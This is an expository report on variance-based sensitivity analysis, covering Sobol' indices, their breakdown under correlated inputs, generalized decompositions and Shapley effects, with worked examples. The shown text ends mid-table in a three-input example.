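# Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs

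## What does it mean for an uncertain input to matter?

Shapley effects divide the uncertainty in a model's output among its uncertain inputs. They are used in sensitivity analysis, which *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto et al., 2008) defines as the study of how to apportion uncertainty in a model's output to the different sources of uncertainty in its input. The model can be almost anything that turns numbers into a number, such as a simulation of a chemical reactor, a formula for the risk of a portfolio, or a forecast of an epidemic. Shapley effects still add up sensibly when the inputs are correlated, while an older family of measures, the Sobol' indices, may not. This report introduces the Sobol' indices first because every Shapley effect is a weighted sum of differences between them.

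The model is Y = f(X), where X = (X1, …, Xd) is the list of uncertain inputs and Y is the output. Each input has a probability distribution that reflects measurements, expert opinion or physical bounds. An analyst draws a value for every input, runs the model, records Y, and repeats this perhaps thousands of times. The spread of the recorded values is the uncertainty about the output. Only quantities that the analyst varies can add to this spread, so a constant fixed in the code adds nothing, even if its true value is in doubt.

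The output variance, Var(Y) = E[(Y − E[Y])²], summarizes that spread as the average squared distance of the result from its mean. Using variance to measure uncertainty is a convention, and Saltelli and colleagues warn that the two are not identical. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) lists the reliance on variance alone as a possible drawback, since other features of a distribution, such as the weight of its tails, may hold further information. Variance remains the standard choice largely because it is convenient to split into parts.

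The derivative, the change in Y per unit change in an input, can be a poor measure of the input's importance because it ignores how uncertain the input is. *Sensitivity Analysis in Practice* (Saltelli, Tarantola and colleagues, 2004) uses the example of a portfolio of three independent holdings whose returns have standard deviations of 4, 2 and 1. With 300 units of each holding, all three derivatives are 300, but the most volatile holding accounts for 16/21 of the output variance, about 76%, and the least volatile for under 5%.

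### Explained and remaining variance

Suppose the analyst could learn the true value of X_i. The best forecast of Y would then be the conditional expectation E[Y | X_i], the average of Y over everything still unknown. On a scatterplot of Y against X_i, cut into thin vertical slices, it is the mean height of the points in each slice. The law of total variance splits the output variance accordingly:

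Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X_i]) + E[Var(Y | X_i)]

Var(E[Y | X_i]) is the explained part, the variance of the slice means. E[Var(Y | X_i)] is the remaining part, the variance within a slice, averaged over all slices. The law of total variance holds for single inputs and for groups, whether or not the inputs are independent.

The remaining variance has to be averaged over an input's possible values because learning that the input has a particular value can increase the output variance. Saltelli and colleagues give the model Y = X1·X2², with X1 uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and X2 uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. The output variance is 0.126. Learning that X2 is 1.5 would raise the variance to 0.42, since a large X2 magnifies the effect of X1, while learning that X2 is 0.5 would lower it to 0.005. Averaged over all values of X2, the remaining variance is again 0.126, so learning X2 alone brings no expected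 reduction, even though Y depends on X2.

### Sobol' indices

The Sobol' indices, which bear the name of the Russian mathematician Ilya M. Sobol', turn this split into shares:

- The closed Sobol' index of a set of inputs u is Var(E[Y | X_u]) / Var(Y), the share of output variance explained by knowing every input in the set.
- The first-order index S_i is the closed index of the single input X_i.
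- The total index T_i is E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y), the expected share of output variance that remains when the analyst knows every input except X_i.

By the law of total variance, T_i equals one minus the closed index of all the other inputs.

For independent inputs a single decomposition ties these indices together. It goes back to Hoeffding in 1948, and Sobol' based his indices on it in 1993, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) recounts. With three inputs it reads

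f(X) = f0 + f1(X1) + f2(X2) + f3(X3) + f12(X1, X2) + f13(X1, X3) + f23(X2, X3) + f123(X1, X2, X3)

where f0 is the mean of Y, f1(X1) = E[Y | X1] − f0 is the effect of X1 by itself, and f12(X1, X2) = E[Y | X1, X2] − f1 − f2 − f0 is what the pair adds beyond the separate effects. This last kind of term is an interaction.

The terms are unique if each must average to zero over any one of its own inputs. Averaging both sides given X1 leaves only f0 + f1(X1), because the inputs are independent, so X2 and X3 keep their ordinary distributions and every term that contains either of them averages to zero. This determines f1. The same step applied to pairs of inputs then determines f12, f13 and f23, and f123 is the remainder. The requirement also makes the terms uncorrelated with one another, because for any two different terms, at least one contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging their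 product over that input gives zero. This property is lost when the inputs are correlated, as *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) notes.

Francom and Nachtsheim get from here to the variance in four steps. They square both sides, subtract f0², take expectations (the cross terms vanish because the pieces are uncorrelated), and use the identity Var(z) = E[z²] − E[z]². The output variance is then the sum of the variances of the pieces. Dividing by Var(Y) turns these variances into shares that are never negative and add up to one. For instance, the share of the pair X1 and X2 is their closed index minus S1 and S2.

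Francom and Nachtsheim apply this to a model of the stress in a material under strain, which has ten uncertain inputs. One input by itself explains about 70% of the output variance, and two others explain about 10% and 5%. The interactions of the dominant input with those two add 6% and 3%. A full account of ten inputs would have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 shares, which is too many to read, so Saltelli and colleagues recommend reporting only the twenty first-order and total indices. An input's total index is the sum of every share in which it takes part.

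### A worked example

Suppose Y = X1 + X2·X3, where the three inputs are independent standard normal variables. X1 has variance 1. The product X2·X3 has mean 0 and variance E[X2²]·E[X3²] = 1, and it is uncorrelated with X1, so Var(Y) = 2.

The product X2·X3 averages to zero, so E[Y | X1] = X1, which has variance 1 and gives a first-order index of S1 = 1/2. E[Y | X2] = X2·E[X3] = 0 for every value of X2, so S2 = 0, and S3 = 0 by symmetry. But E[Y | X2, X3] = X2·X3 has variance 1, so the pair has a closed index of 0.5. Because S2 and S3 are both zero, the pair's interaction share is also 0.5.

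For the total indices, knowing X2 and X3 leaves only the variance of X1, which is 1, so T1 = 0.5. Knowing X1 and X3 leaves a variance of X3², which is 1 on average, so T2 = 0.5, and T3 is also 0.5.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The first-order column sums to less than one because it leaves out the interaction. The total column sums to more than one because it counts the interaction for both X2 and X3. Neither column divides the variance into three shares, as Shapley effects do.

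The example is artificial, but the same pattern is common in models that multiply uncertain quantities. Saltelli and colleagues study a score built from four indicators, each multiplied by an uncertain weight. All four weights have first-order indices of zero, but the weight on the most variable indicator has a total index of 0.578, and interactions between weights and indicators make up about 80% of the output variance. Anyone who looked only at first-order indices would conclude that the choice of weights hardly mattered.

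### Four aims

Whether the first-order or the total index is the right one to read depends on what the analyst wants to do. Saltelli and colleagues argue that importance is not in itself a mathematical concept, and that experts who leave the purpose open can end up with different rankings of the same inputs. They define four aims, which Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, also adopt. A small epidemic model from the 2008 primer illustrates most of them. In a village of 1,000 people, an infection grows at the rate

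Y = 1000·(infection coefficient)·(contact coefficient) − recovery rate − death rate

and it spreads if Y is positive. The infection coefficient is the chance that a contact passes the disease on. It is uniform between 0 and 1, as are the recovery and death rates; the contact coefficient follows a beta distribution with mean 0.22.

Factor prioritisation looks for the input that would reduce output uncertainty most if its true value were known. A health agency with money for one study, for example, wants to know which input to measure. Since nobody knows the true values beforehand, the agency has to choose by the average reduction in uncertainty, which the first-order index measures. From 7,680 model runs, Saltelli and colleagues estimate first-order indices of 0.49 for the infection coefficient and 0.41 for the contact coefficient. The exact values, which can be worked out by hand for this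 simple model, are about 0.42 and 0.44. The two inputs are nearly tied, and sampling error put them in the wrong order.

In factor fixing, the analyst looks for inputs that can be set to a constant with almost no effect on output uncertainty. The recovery and death rates have total indices of about zero, so the analyst can fix them at any plausible value. When inputs are independent, fixing an input has no effect on output variance if and only if its total index is zero. A first-order index of zero is not enough. In the worked example, S2 = 0, but setting X2 to 0 would leave Y = X1 and remove half the variance.

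For both aims, the size of the importances matters as well as their order. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) describes three inputs with scaled importances of 0.29, 0.69 and 0.02, where the input at 0.69 deserves further data collection and the one at 0.02 can be fixed at a constant value. If the three importances were nearly equal, the same ranking would justify neither step.

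The goal of variance cutting is to find the smallest group of inputs that, once learned, would bring the output variance down to a set target. It comes up in risk assessment, for example when a regulator will accept a forecast only if its uncertainty is below a certain level. In the worked example, learning X1 alone lowers the variance from 2 to 1. Any target below 1 requires all three inputs, because every pair still leaves an expected variance of 1.

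Factor mapping identifies the inputs most responsible for putting the output in a particular region, such as a contaminant dose above the legal limit or a loss larger than a bank can bear. In the usual technique, Monte Carlo filtering, the analyst runs the model many times, sorts the runs by whether the output falls in the region, and compares each input's distribution across the two groups. Saltelli and colleagues think that the distribution of an input with a negligible total index is unlikely to differ noticeably between the groups. The epidemic model is a reason for some caution about this. The infection dies out only if 1000 times the product of the two coefficients is smaller than the sum of the recovery and death rates, which never exceeds 2. When the product is that small, the two rates help determine whether the infection dies out, though they contribute almost nothing to the variance.

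### Correlation, rank correlation and copulas

Two inputs are dependent when learning one changes the distribution of the other. The correlation coefficient, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, measures how closely they follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Correlated inputs are always dependent, but dependent inputs can have zero correlation, as a standard normal variable and its square do. Rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the sorted list and correlates the positions, so it detects any tendency to rise together, whether straight or curved. A copula combines the inputs' separate distributions into a full joint distribution. If F1 and F2 are the cumulative distributions of two inputs, their joint cumulative distribution is F(x1, x2) = C(F1(x1), F2(x2)), where C is the copula. To use a Gaussian copula, an analyst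 draws a pair of correlated normal numbers, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile in the corresponding input's distribution. This adds dependence without changing the separate distributions. The choice of copula is a further assumption, because two copulas with the same rank correlation can differ in how often both inputs are extreme at once.

Saltelli and colleagues advise analysts to avoid correlated inputs where they can, because dependent samples are harder to generate and estimating the indices then takes far more model runs. They suggest writing X2 as a function of X1 plus an independent noise input, but concede that this is not always possible. For instance, when a statistical fit estimates several parameters from the same data, the errors in the estimates are generally correlated, and any sample of the parameters has to reflect that correlation.

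## Why do Sobol' indices lose their meaning when inputs are correlated?

When inputs are independent, the output variance divides into non-negative shares that add up to one, and every first-order and total Sobol' index is a sum of some of these shares. With correlated inputs, the indices still exist, because they require only conditional means and variances, but they are no longer sums of shares from a single division of the variance.

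### Two correlated normal inputs

Take the model Y = X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 are normal with mean zero, standard deviations 1 and 2, and correlation 0.5. Their covariance is 0.5·1·2 = 1, so Var(Y) = 1 + 4 + 2·1 = 7. Without the correlation, the variance would be 5. Because a sum has no interactions, the first-order and total indices would then be equal, at 0.2 for X1 and 0.8 for X2.

Because the inputs are correlated, learning X1 also improves the forecast of X2. E[X2 | X1] = 0.5·(2/1)·X1 = X1, so E[Y | X1] = 2·X1, which has variance 4. Similarly, E[X1 | X2] = 0.25·X2, so E[Y | X2] = 1.25·X2, which has variance 6.25. The first-order indices are 4/7 and 6.25/7. For the total indices, X1 has a variance of 1·(1 − 0.5²) = 0.75 once X2 is known, and X2 has a variance of 4·(1 − 0.5²) = 3 once X1 is known.

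| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.571 | 0.107 |
| X2 | 0.893 | 0.429 |
| Sum | 1.464 | 0.536 |

Each index is still correct by its own definition. For example, learning X2 would remove 89.3% of the output variance on average. But the first-order indices now sum to more than one and the total indices to less than one. When inputs are independent, interactions have the opposite effect on these sums.

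Sobol' indices lose their meaning because correlated inputs can explain some of the same variance. If the analyst learns X1 first, it explains 4 units of variance and X2 then explains the other 3. If the analyst learns X2 first, it explains 6.25 units and X1 adds only 0.75. Whichever input comes first explains the 3.25 units they share. The first-order indices count those units twice (4 + 6.25 = 7 + 3.25), and the total indices omit them (0.75 + 3 = 7 − 3.25).

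When inputs are correlated, an input's first-order index can exceed its total index. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (Ruess, 2024) shows that this cannot happen with independent inputs, because the total index then includes the first-order share of the variance. With correlated inputs, the variance doesn't split into such shares. The first-order index of X1 includes the part of X2's effect that can be predicted from X1, while the total index of X1 excludes that part because it conditions on X2.

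A negative correlation can produce the opposite pattern. If the correlation is −0.5, the output variance is 3 and E[X2 | X1] = −X1, which cancels X1 in the sum. For X1 and X2 respectively, the first-order indices are 0 and 0.75 and the total indices are 0.25 and 1, so an analyst who assumed independence would infer strong interactions in a model that has none.

Two more cases show how poorly the indices can reflect the model's formula. Suppose Y = X1, where X1 and X2 are normal with correlation ρ. X2 is then an exogenous input, one that the model does not use but that is correlated with an input it does use. Its total index is zero, yet its first-order index is ρ². *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) considers Y = 10⁶·X1 + X2, with X1 always equal to 10⁶·X2. Either input determines the output completely, so both first-order indices are one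 and both total indices are zero.

### Why the pieces no longer separate

The decomposition for independent inputs relies on X2 having the same distribution whatever the value of X1. If X1 and X2 are correlated, knowing X1 shifts the distribution of X2, so the term f2(X2) no longer averages to zero given X1.

Owen and Prieur show the result for a linear function β1·X1 + β2·X2 of two normal inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ. The usual recipe gives

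- f1 = (β1 + β2·ρ)·X1
- f2 = (β2 + β1·ρ)·X2
- f12 = −β2·ρ·X1 − β1·ρ·X2

These pieces still add up to the function, but they are not orthogonal, meaning the average product of two different pieces is not zero.

Setting β1 = 1, β2 = 2 and ρ = 0.5 gives the example above, with X2 measured in units of its standard deviation. The three pieces are 2·X1, 2.5·X2 and −X1 − 0.5·X2, and their variances are 4, 6.25 and 1.75. These sum to 12, while the output variance is 7. The difference of −5 is twice the sum of the covariances between the pieces, which are 2.5, −2.5 and −2.5.

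The term f12 looks like an interaction, but the model is a plain sum, and f12 only subtracts what f1 and f2 both contain. Its share of the variance is also ambiguous. Dividing the variance of f12 by the output variance gives 0.25, while subtracting both first-order indices from the pair's closed index gives 1 − 1.464 = −0.464. The two calculations always agree when the inputs are independent.

### Impossible combinations

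Correlation also breaks the usual way of estimating the indices. Sobol's "pick-freeze" method draws two samples of the inputs and builds a third by taking, say, X1 from the first and the other inputs from the second. The covariance between the outputs of the first and third samples then estimates Var(E[Y | X1]). This works because independent inputs can be recombined without changing their joint distribution.

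Swapping coordinates between samples fails in a simple example from Owen and Prieur, where two inputs can take only the joint values (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). When X1 is 1, X2 can only be 0. If the three points are equally likely and the analyst swaps coordinates anyway, on average one recombined row in nine is (1,1), a point that never occurs and where the model may not run. Their second example is a uniform distribution on the triangle where X1 ≤ X2, and swapping coordinates there puts on average one row in six outside the triangle. They point out that such regions are common in engineering, where safety or cost limits tie the inputs together.

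Correlated normal inputs can take any combination of values, but swapping still gives wrong estimates. In the two-input example, the recombined rows pair X1 with an unrelated X2, so the estimates tend to 2/7 = 0.286 for X1 and 5/7 = 0.714 for X2 instead of 0.571 and 0.893. The wrong values sum to one, so nothing alerts the analyst to the error. Conditional sampling corrects this by drawing X2 from its distribution given the frozen value of X1.

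### Grouping inputs or making them independent

The simplest fix is to group correlated inputs so that the groups are independent of one another, and to compute Sobol' indices for the groups. The shares of the groups and of their interactions then add up to one again. Iooss and Prieur object that an analyst may need an index for each input. In the two-input example, the only group is the pair, and its index is 1, which doesn't help to compare X1 with X2.

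Another approach replaces the inputs with independent ones. The Rosenblatt transform does this for any continuous joint distribution. It takes the inputs in some order and converts each to its percentile, given all the inputs before it:

- U1 = F1(X1)
- U2 = F2(X2 | X1)
- U3 = F3(X3 | X1, X2), and so on.

The new inputs U1, U2, … are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the output is a function of them, so the ordinary Sobol' decomposition applies. But U1 contains all the information in X1, including what X1 shares with the other inputs, while U2 contains only the part of X2 that can't be predicted from X1. Transforming the inputs in a different order gives different new inputs, and d inputs have d! possible orders.

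Mara, Tarantola and Annoni proposed in 2015 to use only d of these orders, each starting from a different input and cycling through the rest. They compute four indices per input. The full first-order and full total indices come from the order in which the input is first, and include its dependence on the other inputs. The independent first-order and independent total indices come from the order in which it is last, and exclude that dependence. Iooss and Prieur show that the full first-order index is the classical first-order index, and the independent total index is the classical total index.

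For the two-input example, the order X1, X2 means writing X2 = X1 + e, where e is independent noise with variance 3. Then Y = 2·X1 + e, and the variance of 7 splits into 4 for X1 and 3 for the part of X2 that is independent of X1. The other order gives Y = 1.25·X2 + e′, with 6.25 for X2 and 0.75 for the part of X1 that is independent of X2. Because the model is a sum, the first-order and total versions of each index are equal. Dividing by 7 gives X1 full indices of 0.571 and independent indices of 0.107, and X2 full indices of 0.893 and independent indices of 0.429.

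Each order divides the variance cleanly, but X1 accounts for 57% of it in one order and 11% in the other, and the method gives no basis for choosing between them. The four indices describe the dependence but do not divide the variance among the inputs. Iooss and Prieur add that the only known general inequalities among these indices are that each first-order index is at most the total index of the same kind. The method also requires either the conditional distributions of the inputs or, for a simpler sampling scheme, a rank correlation matrix that describes the dependence. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018) report that estimating all four indices for d inputs takes 4dN model runs, where N is the sample size.

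### A decomposition with weaker requirements

A third line of work keeps the original inputs but relaxes the orthogonality requirement. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Stone in 1994 and Huang in 1998, and credits Hooker with recasting it in 2007 as an optimisation problem. Each piece must be orthogonal only to all functions of any strict subset of its own inputs, a property called hierarchical orthogonality. For example, f12 must be orthogonal to any function of X1 alone or of X2 alone, so it contains only interaction, but f1 and f2 may be correlated with each other.

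Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, used this decomposition to define sensitivity indices. The index of a set of inputs is the variance of its piece plus the covariances of that piece with the pieces not orthogonal to it, all divided by Var(Y). These indices always sum to one, and they equal the usual variance shares when the inputs are independent.

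For two inputs, an analyst can find the pieces by repeated correction. The analyst starts with f2 = 0 and sets f1 to the conditional mean of Y given X1, then sets f2 to the conditional mean of Y − f1 given X2, updates f1 using the new f2, and continues until the pieces stop changing. Each step also subtracts the overall mean. In the two-input example, f1 goes from 2·X1 to 1.25·X1 to 1.0625·X1 and settles at X1, while f2 goes from 0.75·X2 to 0.9375·X2 and settles at X2. The interaction piece is zero, as expected for a sum. The variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is 1, so the indices are (1 + 1)/7 = 0.286 and (4 + 1)/7 = 0.714. Careless swapping produces the same numbers only because the model is linear.

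Chastaing and colleagues test the method on Y = X1 + X2 + X1·X2, with inputs drawn from a mixture of independent and correlated normal distributions. The estimated classical first-order indices are 0.64 and 0.65, which already sum to more than one. The generalised indices are 0.39 for each input and 0.22 for the interaction. Each 0.39 consists of 0.25 from the variance of the input's own component and 0.14 from its covariance with the other input's component.

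This approach has two weaknesses. To prove that the pieces exist and are unique, Chastaing and colleagues assume that, for every way of splitting the inputs into two groups, the joint density is at least M times the product of the two groups' densities, for some constant M > 0. This rules out holes such as the missing point (1,1), and it also rules out correlated normal inputs. For two normal inputs with correlation 0.5, at a point where one is t standard deviations above its mean and the other t below, the joint density is 1.15·exp(−t²) times the product of the separate densities. This factor is about 0.00014 at t = 3 and shrinks towards zero as t grows, so no constant M works. For two continuous inputs, the condition depends only on the copula, so a Gaussian copula with any nonzero correlation fails it. Chastaing and colleagues show that other copulas satisfy it, including the Frank family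 and any mixture that gives some weight to independence. Cutting off the normal distributions at three standard deviations would also satisfy the condition, but with M below 0.001, and their bound on the stability of the decomposition weakens as M shrinks.

The indices can also be negative, because a covariance can be. Owen and Prieur regard this as a conceptual failure, since an input that the model ignores has zero importance and so ranks above an input that the model uses but whose index is negative. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) splits the first-order index into a variance part and a covariance part, and acknowledges that an analysis's conclusions may depend on this split.

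### What later work restores

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, removed most of the restriction on the joint distribution. They prove that every output with finite variance has a unique, hierarchically orthogonal decomposition under two conditions. The first excludes perfect functional dependence, such as one input being an exact function of another. The second limits the strength of the remaining dependence. For every pair of input groups, they take the largest correlation between a function of one group and a function of the other, after removing what the groups share. The matrix with ones on the diagonal and the negatives of these correlations elsewhere must be positive definite.

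Two normal inputs meet both conditions unless they are perfectly correlated, because the largest correlation between functions of them is the absolute value of ρ. The three-point distribution also meets them. Any function on those points equals a constant plus a multiple of X1 plus a multiple of X2, with no interaction term. So the theorem covers both cases that the density condition excludes.

Il Idrissi and colleagues also explain why conditional means are misleading when inputs are correlated. The conditional mean of Y given X1 is an orthogonal projection, the function of X1 closest to Y, so it includes everything about X2 that X1 predicts. The correct component for X1 comes from an oblique projection, which removes the other components even though they are not perpendicular to it. In the two-input example, the orthogonal projection gives 2·X1 and the oblique one gives X1. They prove that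 the usual formula based on conditional means yields the decomposition if and only if the inputs are independent.

The decomposition yields four measures. The structural contribution of an input is the variance of its own piece, and the correlative contribution is the sum of its covariances with other pieces. The pure interaction effect is the Sobol' share that would hold if the inputs were independent but kept their separate distributions, rescaled to the actual output variance. The dependence effect is the variance of the difference between the oblique and the orthogonal projection. In the example, X1 and X2 have structural contributions of 1 and 4, correlative contributions of 1 each, and dependence effects of 1 and 0.25. These measures show how much of the output variance is due to correlation, which the classical indices obscure.

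Computing the pieces was harder than proving that they exist, and Il Idrissi and colleagues named estimation as the main obstacle to using their indices. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) aimed to construct a basis (a set of building-block functions) for yes-or-no inputs with any joint distribution, and *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) treats inputs that take a finite number of categories. Ferrere and colleagues extended the approach to continuous inputs. Each of their building blocks is a product of polynomials that average to zero over the input range, divided by the joint density of the inputs involved. When a block is multiplied by a function of only some of those inputs and averaged, the density cancels and the polynomials make the result zero. This guarantees hierarchical orthogonality,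 so the analyst only has to estimate the coefficients, for instance by least squares.

This approach requires the inputs to lie in a bounded box with a density bounded above and away from zero, which again excludes normal inputs unless the analyst truncates them. Ferrere and colleagues present their estimator as a proof of concept and leave its convergence rates to later work. In their experiments, single inputs and pairs often captured most of the output variance. TreeHFD, an alternative that Bénard introduced in 2025, estimates the pieces from a data sample with ensembles of decision trees. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still describes the computation in practice as a difficult, open problem.

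The contributions can be negative even when they are computed exactly. Suppose the two inputs have a correlation of −0.8 instead of 0.5. The output variance is 1.8 and the covariance is −1.6, so the structural and correlative contributions of X1 add up to (1 − 1.6)/1.8 = −0.333, and those of X2 to 1.333. Yet learning X1 would reduce the output variance by 20% on average. Owen and Prieur avoid the problem by using closed Sobol' indices, which exist for any joint distribution as long as the output variance is finite, and which never fall when the analyst learns another input. Applying the Shapley value to these indices gives X1 and X2 shares of 0.339 and 0.661 in the original example, where the correlation is 0.5.

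## How do Shapley effects share out the variance?

The shares of 0.339 and 0.661 for Y = X1 + X2 are averages over the two orders in which an analyst could learn the inputs. X1 explains 4 of the 7 units of output variance when learned first and 0.75 when learned second, an average of 2.375, or 33.9%. The average for X2 is 4.625, or 66.1%. If the inputs were independent, the order would not matter, and the shares would be 0.2 and 0.8.

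The same method works for any number of inputs. An input's Shapley effect is the increase in explained variance from learning that input, averaged over all orders in which the inputs could become known and divided by the output variance.

### Where the rule comes from

The averaging rule comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might divide the proceeds. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings when the amount each player adds depends on who else is taking part. Each player's share, called the Shapley value, is the average amount that player adds on joining, over all orders in which the group could assemble.

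The same average appeared in statistics in 1980, in a textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. They applied it to linear regression, where R² is the share of an outcome's variance that the predictors explain. If the predictors are correlated, the rise in R² from adding one of them depends on which are already in the regression. Their measure, called LMG after their initials, averages this rise over all orders in which the predictors can be added.

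In 2014, Art Owen applied the Shapley value to general models with independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, considered dependent inputs and named the effects. Their experiments showed that first-order and total indices, even when used together, can misrepresent how sensitive an output is to inputs that interact or depend on one another. In 2017, Owen and Prieur made the conceptual case for using Shapley effects with dependent inputs. According to Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, the effects became popular mainly because they add up to the overall variance.

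### Inputs as players

In sensitivity analysis, the inputs are the players, and a coalition is a set u of inputs. Its worth, c(u), is its closed Sobol' index. The empty set is worth zero, and the full set is worth one because the inputs together determine the output.

The shares depend on how worth is defined as well as on the averaging. Suppose the worth of a set were the variance of the sum of its members. In the two-input example, the worths would be 1 for X1, 4 for X2 and 7 for both, and Shapley's rule would give 2 to X1 and 5 to X2. Owen and Prieur note that this definition generally gives each input its covariance with the sum of all the inputs, which can be negative. Using the closed index as the worth prevents negative shares because adding an input to a set never reduces the variance the set explains.

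Shapley derived his rule from requirements that a fair division should meet. In the form that Owen and Prieur use, there are four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of the full set.
- Symmetry: if two inputs add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them, their shares are equal.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any set has a share of zero.
- Additivity: if the worth function is the sum of two other worth functions, each input's share is the sum of its shares under those two.

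Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Giving each of the d inputs 1/d of the variance, for example, satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity, but gives a positive share to inputs that add nothing.

The uniqueness proof is short enough to sketch. Take a simple game in which a set is worth m if it contains every member of some group T, and nothing otherwise. Inputs outside T never add anything, so their shares are zero by the dummy axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry makes their shares equal, and efficiency then sets each one at m/|T|, where |T| is the number of members. Every worth function is a sum of simple games like this, one for each possible group, so additivity determines all the shares. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, write the result as

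Sh_i = Σ m(T)/|T|, summed over all groups T that contain i

where m(T) is the part of T's worth that its smaller subsets do not account for. For a pair, m is c(1,2) − c(1) − c(2). In the running example this is −0.464, the overlap between the two inputs with a minus sign. Half of it, −0.232, goes to each input, and 0.571 − 0.232 = 0.339.

Additivity is the least intuitive of the axioms. Its meaning is plain when Y is the sum of two functions of separate, independent groups of inputs. The explained variances then add, so an analyst can study the two parts separately and combine the results. When the inputs are correlated, additivity also determines how to divide the overlap, which is harder to justify by intuition alone. Dividing the overlap in proportion to the first-order indices would give shares of 0.390 and 0.610. In a two-input game, that rule satisfies the other three axioms but violates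 additivity.

The even split can also be justified without additivity. In *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) characterise the Shapley value using only efficiency and a condition called balanced contributions. Under this condition, adding X2 changes the share of X1 by exactly as much as adding X1 changes the share of X2. In the example, each share falls by 0.232. Ruess similarly requires each pair of inputs to share equally in the gain from their interactions. Anyone who thinks the input with the larger effect of its own should get more of the overlap will reject balanced contributions, and Herin and colleagues develop a proportional alternative to meet that objection.

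### Two formulas for one number

The usual formula for the Shapley effect runs over subsets:

Sh_i = Σ [|u|!·(d − |u| − 1)! / d!] · [c(u ∪ {i}) − c(u)], summed over all sets u that do not contain i

The other formula runs over orders:

Sh_i = (1/d!) Σ [c(P ∪ {i}) − c(P)], summed over all d! orders, where P is the set of inputs that come before i

They agree because many orders produce the same set P. The inputs in u can come before i in |u|! arrangements, and the remaining inputs can follow in (d − |u| − 1)! arrangements. The weight in the subset formula is therefore the fraction of all d! orders in which exactly the inputs in u precede i.

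With two inputs, the subset formula for X1 has two terms. The empty set has weight 0!·1!/2! = 1/2 and the set {X2} has weight 1!·0!/2! = 1/2, so

Sh_1 = ½·c(1) + ½·[1 − c(2)]

With two inputs, the order formula averages over two orders. X1 adds c(1) in the order X1, X2 and 1 − c(2) in the order X2, X1. Averaging these gives the same expression, ½·0.571 + ½·0.107 = 0.339.

Since 1 − c(2) is the total index of X1, an input's Shapley effect in any two-input model is halfway between its first-order index and its total index, however strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

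With three inputs, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single input and 1/3 for the pair. Each position in the order (first, middle or last) therefore has a total weight of 1/3, and the middle position's weight is split equally between the two inputs that could come before it.

Weighting all orders equally is an assumption. Herin and colleagues quote Shapley, who described his value as an assessment "based on either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". In sensitivity analysis, this means that the effect does not depend on which input an analyst could measure first.

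### Explained or remaining variance

An analyst could also define the worth of a set u as the share of output variance that remains, on average, when every input outside the set is known. This is the set's total index, 1 − c(−u), where −u stands for the inputs not in u. When inputs are correlated, the two definitions can give very different values. X1 alone is worth 0.571 by explained variance and 0.107 by remaining variance. Song and colleagues showed that both definitions give the same Shapley effects.

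The reason is that the remaining-variance worth reverses the orders. Suppose i joins after the inputs in P, and the inputs in F come later. By remaining variance, the gain is

[1 − c(F)] − [1 − c(F ∪ {i})] = c(F ∪ {i}) − c(F)

This is what i would add by explained variance if the inputs in F had come first, as they do in the reversed order. Averaging over all orders gives every order and its reverse equal weight, so both worths give the same result. In the example, X1 gains 0.107 in first place and 1 − 0.429 = 0.571 in second place by remaining variance, which are its gains by explained variance with the places swapped.

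Herin and colleagues point out that rules that weight the orders unequally do not generally have this property. Because Shapley effects have it, an analyst can estimate whichever of the two quantities is more convenient.

### Independent inputs and interactions

When the inputs are independent, m(T) is the variance share of the group T from the Sobol' decomposition. The Shapley effect then splits each share equally among the inputs in the group, so an input gets all of its own first-order share, half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

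For Y = X1 + X2·X3 with independent standard normal inputs, X1 has a Shapley effect of 0.5, and X2 and X3 each have 0.25 because they split the variance from their interaction equally.

The equal-share rule also explains why the Shapley effect of an independent input always lies between its first-order index and its total index, as Owen proved in 2014. The first-order index leaves out the input's interactions, the Shapley effect includes a fraction of each, and the total index includes them in full. Since no share is negative, each of these measures is at least as large as the one before it. Borgonovo and colleagues call this the bracketing property.

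### Three inputs, two of them correlated

Iooss and Prieur used the same model to show that bracketing can fail when inputs are correlated. Let X1 and X3 have a correlation of 0.7, and let X2 stay independent of both. The output variance is still 2. X3 now carries information about X1, so E[Y | X3] = 0.7·X3, which has variance 0.49. Likewise E[Y | X1, X2] = X1 + 0.7·X1·X2, which has variance 1 + 0.49 = 1.49. Dividing these and the other explained variances by 2 gives the worth of every set:

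| Set | Worth |
|---|---|
| X1 | 0.5 |
| X2 | 0 |
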